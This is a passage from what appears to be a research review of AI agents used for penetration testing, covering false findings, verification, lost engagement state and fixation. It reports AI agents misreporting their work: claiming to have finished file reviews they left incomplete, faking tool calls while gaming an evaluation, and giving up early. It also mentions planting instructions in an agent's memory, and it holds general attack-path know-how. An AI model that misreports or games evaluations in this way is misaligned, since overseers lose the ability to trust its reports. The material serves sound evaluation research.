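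One proposed cause is that agents treat plausible output as proof. The decoy flag fits this explanation, and Peng and colleagues tested whether a different model would avoid the mistake. They put Claude Opus 4.6 into one of the systems and GPT-5.2 into another. Both combinations produced a false flag on the same puzzle, so changing the model was not enough to prevent the error. But the researchers did not rerun the puzzle without the decoy, so their test does not show whether those runs could otherwise have found the real flag.

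Another possible cause is pressure to give an answer that looks finished. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training might create this pressure in two ways. Graders may prefer a confident summary to an honest report of partial work, which teaches the model to present its work as finished. The training tasks may also be so easy that the model always does the work it reports, so it never learns the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished. The researchers tested neither explanation. They made sure the files fitted within every model's context window, so a lack of room cannot explain the unopened files.

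Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. To reduce such claims, the company added impossible tasks to its training and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This is only indirect evidence about the training changes, because no one can tell how much they helped without comparing the same model trained without them.

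Evidence is mixed on whether agents make more false claims when tasks are harder. METR found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, but Advani found more false claims of success on easier ones, where agents declared completion after little exploration. Both results may be right, since the two measured different behaviour, but the difficulty of the work cannot fully explain false claims.

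Another suspected cause of false claims is that the same model both acts and judges the results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ATOBench* that a penetration-testing agent chooses its own probes and also decides what the responses prove. None of these studies compares such an agent with one whose findings go to an independent judge. In the closest experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to hand parts of a review to subagents, which are further copies of a model working under the main one. The agents opened more files overall. But when a review was still incomplete, the Claude models misled the reader more often with subagents than alone, while the GPT models did so about equally often in both cases. The subagents helped with the reading but were not told to check the final report, so the effect of independent judging remains untested.

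### Why rare errors can fill a report

Even an agent that seldom raises a false alarm can report mostly false findings. In a hypothetical example, an agent tests 1,000 endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests), 20 of which have a real flaw. If it catches 80% of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound endpoints, it reports 16 real flaws and 49 false ones, so only about 25% of its findings are valid.

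*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of tools for AI-driven penetration testing, gives the general formula:

share of valid findings = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Here π is the share of endpoints that are flawed, η is the share of flaws the agent catches, and φ is the false-alarm rate. The next table shows the invented example with one thing changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Real flaws reported | False findings | Share valid |
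|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| The agent catches every flaw | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% | 16 | about 10 | 62% |
| Half of the endpoints are flawed | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| A second check keeps 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones | about 14 | about 5 | 75% |
| A second check keeps 90% of real findings and 50% of false ones | about 14 | about 25 | 37% |

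Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of the agent's submissions that are valid, but catching more flaws barely changes it. The agent also looks excellent when half of the endpoints are flawed, even with the same error rates. Practice targets full of planted flaws can therefore make an agent's reports seem more reliable than they would be on a well-kept network. The valid share on a real network can only be learned by checking the submissions there, as researchers did when they compared an agent called ARTEMIS with human testers.

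*Agentic Security* describes a real case in which software was testing whether prompts could make an AI model break its rules. The software reported many successes, but most were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. Scorers of this kind look for telltale strings, and according to the paper they flag roughly 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If one attempt in ten really succeeded, only a quarter of the reported successes would be genuine.

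### Checks and what they miss

Reproducing a finding means repeating the attack, preferably on a fresh copy of the target, and looking for an effect that only the flaw could cause. In *CyberGym-E2E*, that effect is a crash, and an agent gets no credit for a flaw until its input causes a crash, however well it words its claim.

It can also keep true findings from being marked false. In about 60% of the Opus 4.5 runs that found a flaw, patched it and kept the program working, the flaw was different from the one on record. An evaluator who checked the reports against a list of known flaws would have called these findings false.

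Reproducing a result also has limits as a check. Shi and colleagues saw a few patches that blocked the crash where it appeared without fixing the underlying defect, yet could pass every stage. Many web flaws and errors in business rules cause no crash, so a crash test cannot confirm them. Public information reported as a secret will pass because the download works every time. To catch that error, the checker must also test whether the access breaks a rule.

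A target that gives misleading responses can defeat reproduction altogether. Chen and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5.5, against a deliberately vulnerable web shop in 225 matched pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the agent saw the shop's real responses. In the other, software between the agent and the shop changed selected responses to hide a flaw that was still present and could be proved another way. A run counted as successful only if the agent obtained evidence of the flaw and reported it with support from the record.

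| Hidden flaw | How often the software hid it | Success with real responses | Success with changed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to another customer's basket | First two attempts | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Password data exposed in a login token | First time only | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Database commands accepted from a visitor (SQL injection) | Every matching attempt | 44.0% | 0% |

With the SQL injection flaw hidden, the agents took a median of 14 more actions, 9 of them repeats, but never recovered the proof. In 19 of the 75 runs they tried a different approach, which also failed. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs did not help. Repeating a request can overcome a response that is wrong once or twice, but not one that is wrong every time. If something on the network may be changing the responses, a failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence that a finding was false.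 The experiment only hid real flaws, so it does not show how often agents would report decoy flaws.

Another check requires the agent to support each claim with exact tool output. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) calls this evidence a receipt. Each receipt contains the raw output, the target, the action, the time and a digital fingerprint of the content. A program outside the model determines whether the receipt supports the claim, and agreement from another model does not count as evidence. To test the harness, an evaluator inserts a convincing fake receipt and checks that the report does not present the finding as established fact.

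This method should catch a password that appears nowhere in the tool output. It can also correct an exaggerated finding without discarding the part that is true. If an agent shows that a login page allows unlimited guesses and then claims that it could take over every account, dos Santos would keep the finding about unlimited guesses and remove the unproven claim about account takeover. But he built the tool he studied, and he has not measured how much these rules reduce false findings.

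Even an exact quotation can be poor evidence, as with the decoy flag, which was real text from a real page. The record must also be kept where the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

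A separate verifier, either a person or another model, can catch errors that the agent has accepted as true. But a model that reads only the agent's account may accept the same errors. Advani found that model judges often miss false claims of success because they treat a confident ending as a sign of completion. Simple statistical classifiers detected these claims reliably within each set of tasks.

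A verifier is more reliable when it works from evidence that the agent did not write. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge a list of the files each agent had actually opened. Chen and colleagues gave two judges the relevant parts of the record without identifying the model. The judges agreed on 416 of 450 reports, and a human expert then audited every result. These methods let researchers measure false claims well, but neither study tested whether adding a verifier to a working agent reduces them.

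The clearest measured benefit of checking is that agents solve more tasks, not that they report more honestly. When a run failed validation, Shi and colleagues started a new one with a summary of the old run and an explanation of the failure. This raised the share of tasks solved from 34.1% to 41.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 10.6% to 15.4% for Sonnet 4.5.

### The cost of validation

People have to check agents' findings where automatic checks fall short. In June 2026, Pentest-Tools, which sells security-testing software, surveyed 158 practitioners for *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026). All of them used AI-assisted tools. Among those who used AI to generate findings, 87.8% said the results needed significant manual validation.

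That is not the share of findings that were false. According to ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time*, just over six in ten said between 5% and 25% of their findings needed this work, and 27% said more than 25% did. These are practitioners' estimates, and no one checked them against a sample of findings.

One respondent spent two days sorting 300 findings and judged 250 of them to be junk, including duplicates, flaws that no one could exploit, and made-up CVE entries (CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). At that pace, 500 findings would take more than three days. Only about one in five respondents had a process for sorting 500 or more findings from a single engagement. Another 39% said that volume would strain their team, and 30% called it unmanageable.

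False findings can also burden people who never chose to use the tool. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* describes how cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, received a flood of automated reports that were well written but lacked a working demonstration. It also cites research in which readers preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity even when the explanations were wrong, so manual checking will miss some errors too. ITPro reports that respondents to the Pentest-Tools survey also said false findings make people doubt the true ones.

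Pentest-Tools has a commercial interest in these results. *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said* uses the survey to introduce the company's own AI product, advertised as having zero false positives. The product reports a flaw only after exploiting it under controlled conditions. The company bases its zero-false-positive claim on its own trials, bug-bounty programmes and client work, but does not say how many findings were checked or how many real flaws the confirmation step discarded. A tool can avoid false findings by dropping everything it cannot exploit, so a buyer also needs to know how many real flaws it misses.

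## Losing track of hosts, credentials and earlier results

An agent can also lose track of a correct finding. It may discover a valid password in the first hour and later act as if it had never found it, or try the password on the wrong machine. The trajectory still contains enough information to work out the correct engagement state, but the agent is no longer using that state to decide what to do.

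### Five kinds of state loss

The simplest cause is a full context window. A hypothetical agent with a 200,000-token window and tool outputs of 4,000 tokens each could hold only 50 outputs, even if its instructions and reasoning took up no space. The 51st output would push out the first, along with any password it contained. At the end of a 300-step engagement, the agent could see only the last sixth of its outputs.

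The harness can summarise old outputs instead of deleting them. Suppose it replaces the oldest 40 outputs (160,000 tokens) with a 4,000-token summary. This makes room for 39 more outputs but leaves an average of 100 tokens for each of the 40 old ones. The summary might include the fact that the file server has several user accounts but omit the one password that a later step needs. When the window fills up again, the harness has to summarise the summary, and more details may be lost.

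An agent can also fail to use a fact that is still in its context window. A scan may print hundreds of lines with one useful line in the middle, and the model may miss it.

Sometimes the agent keeps a fact but attaches it to the wrong host or account. For example, it may copy the password for the database server's backup account correctly but record it under an account of the same name on the web server, where the login then fails.

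Facts that the agent observed correctly also go out of date. An administrator changes a password, a session times out, or a route closes because the machine carrying it restarts.

Context loss covers facts that the agent no longer sees or doesn't notice. Misfiled or outdated facts are a different problem, because the agent still has the fact and reminding it would make it more likely to repeat the mistake. The five kinds leave different signs in the record.

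| What happened to the fact | Sign in the record | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The window pushed it out | An early output contains the fact, and the agent later searches for it again | The text sent to the model at the later step does not contain it |
| A summary dropped it | The agent uses the fact before the summary and never afterwards | The original outputs contain it, but the summary does not |
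| The model overlooked it | The model's comment on an output leaves out the important line | The text sent to the model contains that line |
| The agent misfiled it | A correct value appears with the wrong machine or user name | The value works where it belongs |
| It went out of date | An action that worked earlier now fails | The target's present state differs from the recorded one |

Evaluators often can't tell from the trajectory alone whether a fact was missing from the model's context or the model overlooked it, because the trajectory doesn't show which parts of the history the model could read at a given step. They therefore need to keep the exact text that the harness sent at each step. Even then, a repeated scan may be deliberate, since rescanning is a sensible way to check for changes. The most direct test is to restore the missing line and rerun the agent from that point.

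### Lost state in web puzzles

In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their agent, Intentest, with five existing systems on web puzzles from real hacking competitions. All six systems used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had at most 40 rounds per puzzle, where a round is one pass through the agent's loop.

The researchers then read the failure logs of VulnBot, whose cooperating agents share their notes as plain text. It had the highest overall score of the five existing systems. They found several ways in which it lost track:

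- VulnBot ran its tools on an attack machine that it reached by remote login. In long tasks it confused this machine with the target and searched for the flag on the wrong host.
- A flag appeared in the middle of a long list of system settings. The model's summary mentioned only that it had collected the settings.
- VulnBot planned and ran stages that it had already finished. As tasks grew longer, it also began to doubt flags that it already had, checked them again and raised false alarms.
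- In some runs it had gained a command line on the target but decided that the exploit had failed. The resulting detour roughly doubled the number of rounds.

The model overlooked the flag when it read the output, then left it out of the summary it wrote for later steps. If the log had kept only the summaries, an evaluator could not have known that the agent had reached the flag.

Wang and colleagues don't count how often each problem occurred, and they describe logs from only one of the five existing systems. They suggest that Claude Code failed on the hard puzzles partly because its context was cut short. Another plausible explanation is that it stopped too early. Its instructions allowed it to give up on a puzzle that seemed unsolvable, and its failed runs on hard puzzles ended after an average of 20.5 rounds.

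Intentest keeps its state in a graph of facts and intents. A fact is something the agent has verified by running a command, such as an open port or a leaked file, and no one can edit it once it is in the graph. An intent is a proposed next step, which the harness rejects unless it rests on one or more recorded facts. If the step succeeds, the agent adds what it learned as new facts.

The harness also tries to save the results of unfinished steps. After 180 seconds, it tells the model to stop probing and gives it another 90 seconds to extract any partial facts from the output. Without this, the agent could lose everything found by a scan that timed out.

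The reported percentages correspond to 34 puzzles, which makes it possible to convert them into counts.

| System | Easy (11) | Medium (11) | Hard (12) | Total (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 11 | 10 | 9 | 30 (88%) |
| VulnBot | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 (44%) |
| Claude Code | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 (41%) |
| Pentest-R1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 (35%) |
| PentestGPT | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 (29%) |
| PentestAgent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 (9%) |

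Intentest also needed fewer rounds. Its successful runs took about 7 on average, compared with 12 for Claude Code and 23.6 for VulnBot.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) warns that studies of hacking harnesses often change the model and the harness together, so readers can't tell which one raised the score. Using one model for every system avoids this problem. But besides its graph, Intentest has its own scheduler and a library of attack patterns taken from published reports and exercises.

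When Wang and colleagues switched off the component that searches this library, Intentest solved the same puzzles but took longer. Successful runs rose from 7.2 to 10.8 rounds on medium puzzles and from 9.4 to 18.3 on hard ones. The researchers could not remove the graph because the rest of the system depends on it. The doubled success rate is therefore good evidence that the whole harness helps, but only suggestive evidence that the graph does, as they acknowledge.

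One puzzle from this test shows why storing a fact may not be enough. The agent discovered early on that the target had leaked its source code. With the library switched off, it did not connect the leak with its later work and scanned many pages that had no flaw. With the library on, it compared the leaked code with the public version of the same program, found the part that differed and eventually reached the flag. The graph was running both times, so even with the library off, the agent seems to have had the leak on record but not seen how to use it.

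### Repetition with and without forgetting

An agent may repeat work even when it still has the results. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and three modular systems, mostly on public practice machines. One failure they describe is "redundant looping and context loss", in which agents reissued completed commands or retried subtasks without regard to earlier results. Single models generally kept their context better than the basic modular systems. Dividing the work among modules may help with planning, but it also creates more handovers where results can be lost.

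The researchers attribute 68% of the looping failures to prompts that gave no clear condition for stopping, 22% to modules that did not share their state, and 10% to a tendency to repeat safe steps. Limits of the context window, including information buried in long prompts, caused half of the failures that they classify as gaps in tool and task coverage. The label "context loss" therefore covers many agents that just needed a stopping rule and excludes others that missed crucial information in their prompts.

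Huang and colleagues then added five functions to the modular systems. The table shows the share of subtasks each system initially completed and the reported percentage-point gain from each function.

| Function | What it does | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting rate) | | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Global context memory | Keeps the results of earlier tasks | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
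| Inter-agent messaging | Passes one module's results to the next in a structured form | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Context-conditioned invocation | Blocks redundant or unnecessary actions | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | Changes the plan after a partial failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | Reacts to changes on the network | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

In all three columns, the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Five separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce that total three times. It could happen if the researchers added the functions one at a time until each system completed every subtask, or if they divided the remaining failures among the functions. In the first case, each gain would depend on the order in which the functions were added, and in the second, the gains would be estimates, not measurements. Either way, the figures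 don't show how much an agent would gain from any one function alone.

If we take the figures at face value, memory and messaging together account for a third to a half of the improvement. PenHeal, which already kept a persistent plan, gained the least from memory. Adaptive planning produced the largest gain in two of the three systems, which suggests that many agents also need a way to decide how to use the state they have kept.

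### What gets lost between stages

Web puzzles usually involve a single application, so they reveal little about how well agents keep track of a network. Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, covered this more fully in a review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026, which Help Net Security describes in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. They divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to persistence (keeping access for later use).

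The reviewers found that agents can handle separate stages of an attack but often lose track when moving from one to the next. The agents mix up hosts, identities, credentials, sessions and routes, and forget what they have permission to do. The reviewers attribute most failures in moving between machines to an outdated picture of the network, in which old credentials or routes no longer match the current ones. This is the strongest evidence so far that stale facts are a major problem in their own right.

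One of the reviewers' examples is PentestEval, a benchmark on which complete attacks succeeded only 31% of the time. That figure doesn't by itself show that agents lose state. An agent that started every stage with an accurate record and had an 85% chance of completing each one would complete seven in a row only about 32% of the time. To measure the loss between stages, an evaluator could test each stage from a correct starting state and multiply the success rates. If complete attacks succeed much less often than that product, lost state is a likely cause.

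The research system Incalmo reached the target assets in 37 of 40 environments with several hosts, while the strongest competing system did so in 3. This suggests that agents can often succeed at attacks spanning several machines, at least in a laboratory. But the comparison was between whole systems, so better state-keeping may be only one reason for the difference.

The researchers admit that the review's method has gaps. They used ChatGPT to suggest search terms, find and screen studies, and extract data, although people checked the work and made the final decisions. They did not keep their exact database queries or the number of results from each source, and their records of excluded studies and reviewer disagreements are incomplete. As a result, no one can repeat the search exactly or tell how many relevant studies it missed. Most of the underlying evidence also comes from puzzles, deliberately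 vulnerable applications and practice networks. The review is useful for identifying failures that recur across studies, but not for estimating how often to expect them.

### What different remedies preserve

Developers have tried to keep the engagement state in several forms.

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The general course of the engagement, in little space | Exact values and details that seemed unimportant at the time |
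| Task tree | Which tasks the agent has finished and which it has yet to try | Connections between separate branches |
| External database | Exact values from any point in the engagement | Entries that the agent fails to look up when it needs them |
| Typed records | The host, account and evidence that belong to each fact | Facts that do not fit the fields |

Summaries work poorly for hacking because so much depends on exact strings. A small inaccuracy may not matter in a summary of a normal report, but one wrong character makes a password useless.

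The 2023 PentestGPT study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard without its new system and most often labelled their failures as lost context. PentestGPT therefore kept a plain-language task tree in the context window. Wang and colleagues argue that a tree like this outgrows the window when a network produces many facts. A tree can also make it hard to record links between branches, such as when a password found on one may open a machine on another. Intentest's graph makes these links easier to record, because a single intent can be based on several unrelated facts.

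The newer PentestGPT uses an external database as its memory. It took over four of the five hosts on a Windows practice network, while earlier systems took over two at most. Deng and colleagues credit its gains on multi-step tasks to its method of choosing attack paths as well as its memory.

A database also preserves mistakes. One study in the California State review found that an attacker's web page could plant instructions in a web agent's long-term memory, and that these carried over into later sessions and other websites. A credential the agent invented could persist in the same way.

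Typed records, which have a fixed set of fields, can prevent some of these errors. The California State researchers want an agent to record five things before it tries a credential: where it came from, who owns it, which target the agent may try it on, when it expires and how the agent may check it. In the earlier example of the misfiled password, the record would list the database server as the target, so the harness could block an attempt to use the password on the web server. The agent would also know from the expiry date when it needs to check the password again.

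But developers have to decide in advance what kinds of facts matter. Wang, Shi and colleagues' *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2026) combines a language model with a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions from formal rules. The planner keeps the facts consistent, but the Intentest researchers say it can get stuck when a flaw doesn't match any of the rules. Although they were promoting a competing design, their concern is reasonable, because an unfamiliar flaw may depend on a detail the planner has no category for.

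Intentest's permanent facts suit discoveries that remain true, such as leaked source code, better than temporary conditions such as an open session, which may close a minute later. The agent would then need to add a new fact and recognise that it replaces the old one. Dated database entries make this easier, though a date only shows when the agent last checked.

Better memory also helps only when forgetting is what limits the agent. Lovelace and colleagues gave their agents a memory of what they had already covered and found no gain. The next section describes this experiment.

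### Have larger context windows solved the problem?

Deng and colleagues argue that PentestGPT's summaries mainly made up for the small context windows of older models, a limit that largely disappears once a model can read a million tokens. In the invented example, a million-token window would hold 250 outputs instead of 50, so an engagement of 200 steps would need no summary. Deng and colleagues still think agents will continue to need to keep state outside the window, because context degrades during a long attack even when it fits.

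None of these studies tests the same agent with context windows of different sizes, so the evidence is indirect. When Deng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in five older systems, scores on the 104 web puzzles rose by between 6 and 15 percentage points, but each system took over only one more host on the practice network. This suggests that newer models alone did not remove the main obstacles to a longer attack. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in much more than window size, and the older harnesses may have kept discarding text that would have fit in the newer model's window.

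A larger context window helps with only some kinds of state loss. It lets the harness keep early outputs for longer and delays the need for a summary, but it doesn't ensure that the model notices an important line. VulnBot missed the flag in output it was summarising at the time, so extra room for older outputs would not have helped.

A large context window can also make it harder for the agent to tell which information is current. If the window holds the whole trajectory, it may contain two passwords for the same account, and the agent still has to work out which one is valid. Larger windows have probably solved most of the problem for short engagements against one target, but they have not solved it for attacks across many hosts, where an agent still needs an accurate, up-to-date record.

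Evaluators can test this on a practice network, where they control the machines and know their state. At regular intervals, they can ask the agent to list its current access, working credentials and open sessions, then compare the list with the network's actual state. They should do this on a copy of the run, because writing the list might remind the agent of something it had forgotten.

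## Repetition, fixation and dead ends

An agent with an accurate record of its findings can still spend hours on a path that leads nowhere, or give up on one that would have worked, because it must also keep deciding whether to continue, change course or stop.

### Five patterns and how to measure them

These mistakes need different remedies, although evaluators often describe them all as getting stuck. In the table, a surface is any part of the target that the agent can probe, such as a login page or a file-sharing service.

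| Pattern | What the agent does | How to measure it | What can mislead the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal repetition | Runs the same action again and gets the same result | Count identical tool calls, or tasks with identical objectives | A trivial change of wording hides the repeat |
| Fixation | Changes details of a failed tactic but keeps the tactic | Read the record and count the tries since the last new approach | Readers may disagree about what counts as new |
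| Endless subdivision | Splits one surface into ever smaller checks and never attacks | Count returns to each surface and the share of tasks that attempt an exploit | Some returns follow up real findings |
| Premature commitment | Goes deep into one path before looking at others | Count the paths examined before the first long attempt, and the steps before each switch | Strong evidence can justify going deep at once |
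| Giving up early | Stops with budget left | Record what ended the run, then make the agent continue | The target may have no way in |

Suppose an agent lists the user names on a login page, later tests the page for weak passwords, and later still checks it for a database flaw. Under a loose measure of repetition, this counts as two returns to the same surface, while under a strict measure that counts only identical objectives, there are none. Careful work and endless subdivision can both produce these counts, so the evaluator also has to check what each return added. Chen and colleagues offer a useful test by instructing agents to treat progress as stalled when several actions add no new routes, findings, rejected hypotheses or changes in confidence. Rejecting a hypothesis counts as progress because it rules out a path.

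Simple programs can detect some of these patterns. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes in which two openly released models attempted two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. The testers counted an action as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with identical input at least three times in a row. They called reasoning stagnant if two consecutive passages shared more than 75% of their combined wording.

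| Measure | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with repetitive actions | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed runs on the harder tasks that reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens | about 81% | 19% |
| Failed runs that the agent abandoned | under 10% | about 40% |

Model E kept going without making progress, while Model F often quit. Both solved few of the harder tasks, about 10% for Model E and 8% for Model F. Doubling Model E's token limit produced almost no further successes. Model F may have been right to quit some runs, because a keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of its failed runs, compared with 13% of Model E's.

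An agent can try more commands without changing its approach. On the easier tasks, the testers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from 0.55 to 1.15. Model E then made about 142% more distinct tool calls, but its average score fell by about 39%.

### Adjusting a failed exploit

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of fixation in *AutoPT*. They set up 20 web-hacking tasks based on known vulnerabilities and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on them. When an agent tried an exploit that did not fit the target and got a "page not found" error, it would change the encoding or reorder the parameters instead of trying another exploit. Wu and colleagues note that even inexperienced human testers move on after one or two such failures.

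The paper's table of failure causes has no category for fixation. In the basic harness, the most common label for GPT-4o was giving up early, which applied to 65 of 86 failed runs (76%). The agent would try a few exploits that had no effect, then stop and declare the attack had failed. Fixation may have contributed, since an agent that tries only variations of one exploit can easily conclude that nothing works.

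A harness with a task tree reduced the share of failed GPT-4o runs with this label to 42%. But the number of failed runs rose from 86 to 96, and the share with wrong commands rose from 19% to 66%. Keeping the agent going seems to have exposed other weaknesses.

Wu and colleagues then built AutoPT, which divides an attack into stages and limits the number of steps in each. If an exploit fails, the harness can send the agent back to choose another vulnerability. With GPT-4o mini, the completion rate rose from 22% to 41%. AutoPT also changed how the agent stored its history and used its tools, so making it move on from failed exploits may explain only part of the gain.

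These models are old, but *MazeRunner* (2026) describes the same tendency in a newer system and calls it a depth-first trap. It suggests that failed attempts build up in the context and keep the model's attention on the same path. This explanation comes from reading logs, not from an experiment. To counter the problem, the system keeps a shared list of tasks and clues, so it can choose a different path when adjustments to the current one keep failing.

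### When to abandon a path

An invented example shows how quickly a path can lose its value. Suppose a path has a 30% chance of being viable, meaning that it can work at all, and each try on a viable path succeeds 25% of the time. The first try then has a 7.5% chance of success. After *n* failures, the chance that the path is viable is:

0.3 × 0.75ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.75ⁿ + 0.7)

| Failures so far | Chance that the path is viable | Chance that the next try succeeds |
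|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 24% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 15% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 9% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.6% |

Whether the agent should continue when its next try has a 2.3% chance of success depends on the alternatives. If another path has a 10% chance of being viable, its first try has a 2.5% chance of success. The agent should stay on the original path after four failures, when the next try has a 3.0% chance, and switch after five. If the other path is as promising as the original one was at first, the agent should switch after a single failure. In practice, switching also takes extra work, because the agent has to learn about a new part of the target.

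The calculation assumes that each try is an independent chance to succeed. Five variations of the same bad idea take as much effort as five independent tries, but the agent learns little more about the path from them than from one. A fixated agent can therefore waste effort and then abandon a path that it never properly tested.

A fixed limit on failures has the opposite problem, because it can make an agent abandon many hard paths that could still work. Suppose a path has a 30% chance of being viable, and each try on a viable path succeeds only 5% of the time. After five failures, the chance that the path is viable is still 25%.

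Both problems appear in tests of the newer PentestGPT by Deng and colleagues. The agent scores the difficulty of each path from the estimated number of steps left, the strength of the evidence, the space used in the context window and the results so far. If the difficulty score stays very high after three attempts, the agent drops the path. On 13 practice machines, it went an average of 5.1 steps down a path before switching and made 2.6 successful switches per machine, compared with 12.4 steps and 0.4 switches for the original PentestGPT.

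On a machine called Falafel, the original system obtained a password hash and tried 47 times to crack it, without success. It never tested whether the hash's unusual form would allow a login without the password. As its failures mounted, the newer system looked for other ways to log in, found the relevant documentation in its library and took over the machine.

The same rule hurt the agent on PlayerTwo, the only one of the 13 machines it failed to take over. The agent correctly identified the service to attack, but the service used a custom protocol with no public documentation, and the agent dropped the path after three failed attempts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot distinguish a hopeless path from one that needs a new idea. The system can reopen a dropped path when it finds a credential that might fit, but this did not help here.

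Sometimes a tool gets stuck instead of the model. *Agentic Security* describes a scan that normally finished within an hour but once ran for six, because nothing limited how long the tool could investigate a single parameter. Limiting the number of decisions the model makes would not have stopped the scan.

### An experiment with added memory

Lovelace and colleagues tested whether better memory would stop agents from repeating earlier work. They compared two generations of PentestGPT on three public practice machines, then gave each generation a record of the surfaces it had already explored.

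In the older system, described earlier, Kimi K2.5 planned the attack and a person ran its commands. The newer system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked without a human operator. One copy of the model, the Supervisor, chose each task, and another, the Executor, carried it out. Ordinary software checked their work and stored the results in a database.

The first target, Metasploitable 2, has several independent flaws. The other two, Bob and Tr0ll, require longer attacks, which the researchers divided into 14 subtasks each. The table shows the results without the added memory.

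| Target | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Solved in 5 of 5 runs | Solved in 3 of 3 runs |
| Bob | Stalled in its only run, with 7 of 14 subtasks done | Solved in 3 of 3 runs |
| Tr0ll | Stalled in both runs, with 9 and 7 of 14 subtasks done | Solved in 3 of 3 runs |

The newer system was clearly more capable, but the reason is unclear from this comparison because the model, harness, human role and memory all differed. Published solutions to these machines may also have helped either model.

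Lovelace and colleagues found fixation in all three stalled runs. On Bob, the agent could already run commands and had some ideas for gaining full control, but it spent about six cycles on variations of the same idea and never found the series of credentials that led there. In the first Tr0ll run, it found a file whose name was the password, mistook the file's decoy contents for the password, and then spent about ten cycles guessing logins. The second Tr0ll run, described earlier, combined fixation with lost context and a misread clue.

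In the newer system, the added memory was a set of notes that the Supervisor could read before choosing a task. Software copied every recorded observation into these notes. In the older system, the model made an extra call in each cycle to update a summary of findings and dead ends. The researchers tested the older system's memory only on Metasploitable 2, with five runs in each condition. With it, the average number of cycles stayed at 2.4, but the reasoning time per cycle rose from 99 to 287 seconds.

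The newer system solved every target with and without the notes, so the researchers compared how much work it needed.

| Target | Runs without and with notes | Average decisions without and with notes | Average cost without and with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 3 and 2 | 3.0 and 3.0 | $0.82 and $0.79 |
| Bob | 3 and 3 | 9.3 and 9.0 | $5.99 and $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | 3 and 3 | 9.0 and 6.3 | $3.60 and $3.04 |

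The agent made fewer decisions on Tr0ll with notes, but three runs per condition are too few to rule out chance. Runs in the same condition can vary widely. On Bob, those without notes cost from $1.84 to $10.28 each. The notes also could not have reduced repeated discovery tasks on Tr0ll, because the agent never repeated one there, even without notes.

The strict measure found no repeated discovery on any of the three targets, with or without notes. The loose measure found at most four returns to a surface in any run, and the agent had recorded new evidence before each return. The agent read the notes in 16 of its 27 decisions on Bob, but the attacks were too short to cause the forgetting that the notes were meant to prevent. The newer system solved every run even without notes, so the notes could not raise its success rate.

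The experiment therefore shows that extra memory can add cost without helping on short attacks, but not whether it would help on long ones. Memory can also reduce performance. In an early version, the Executor could also read the notes, and in one task it used so many of its limited turns reading them that it finished one step short of full control.

### Three long runs that gained no foothold

To observe a longer attack, Lovelace and colleagues ran the newer system three times on a machine called Enigma, using Claude Opus 5 without the added notes. The agent used all 60 decisions it was allowed in each run and never gained a foothold.

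Each of the three runs contained one discovery task, 24 to 26 enumeration tasks (listing details such as accounts or pages) and 27 to 32 tests of possible weaknesses. The final records of two runs contain no attempts to exploit a flaw, and the third run's record contains four failed attempts.

The agent again repeated nothing by the strict measure. By the loose measure, it returned to the machine's only two exposed surfaces 20 to 25 times per run, each time with a different objective and after new evidence. It kept dividing the same surfaces into smaller questions instead of using the answers to attack. PentestGPT's maintainers had seen the same pattern in their own run on Enigma and called it over-decomposition.

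Lovelace and colleagues call these runs stalls, but that label is doubtful because their definition requires a period with no new findings, and the agent was still recording new evidence. Reaching the limit shows that the agent was slow to turn evidence into an attack, but not that it would have failed with 100 decisions.

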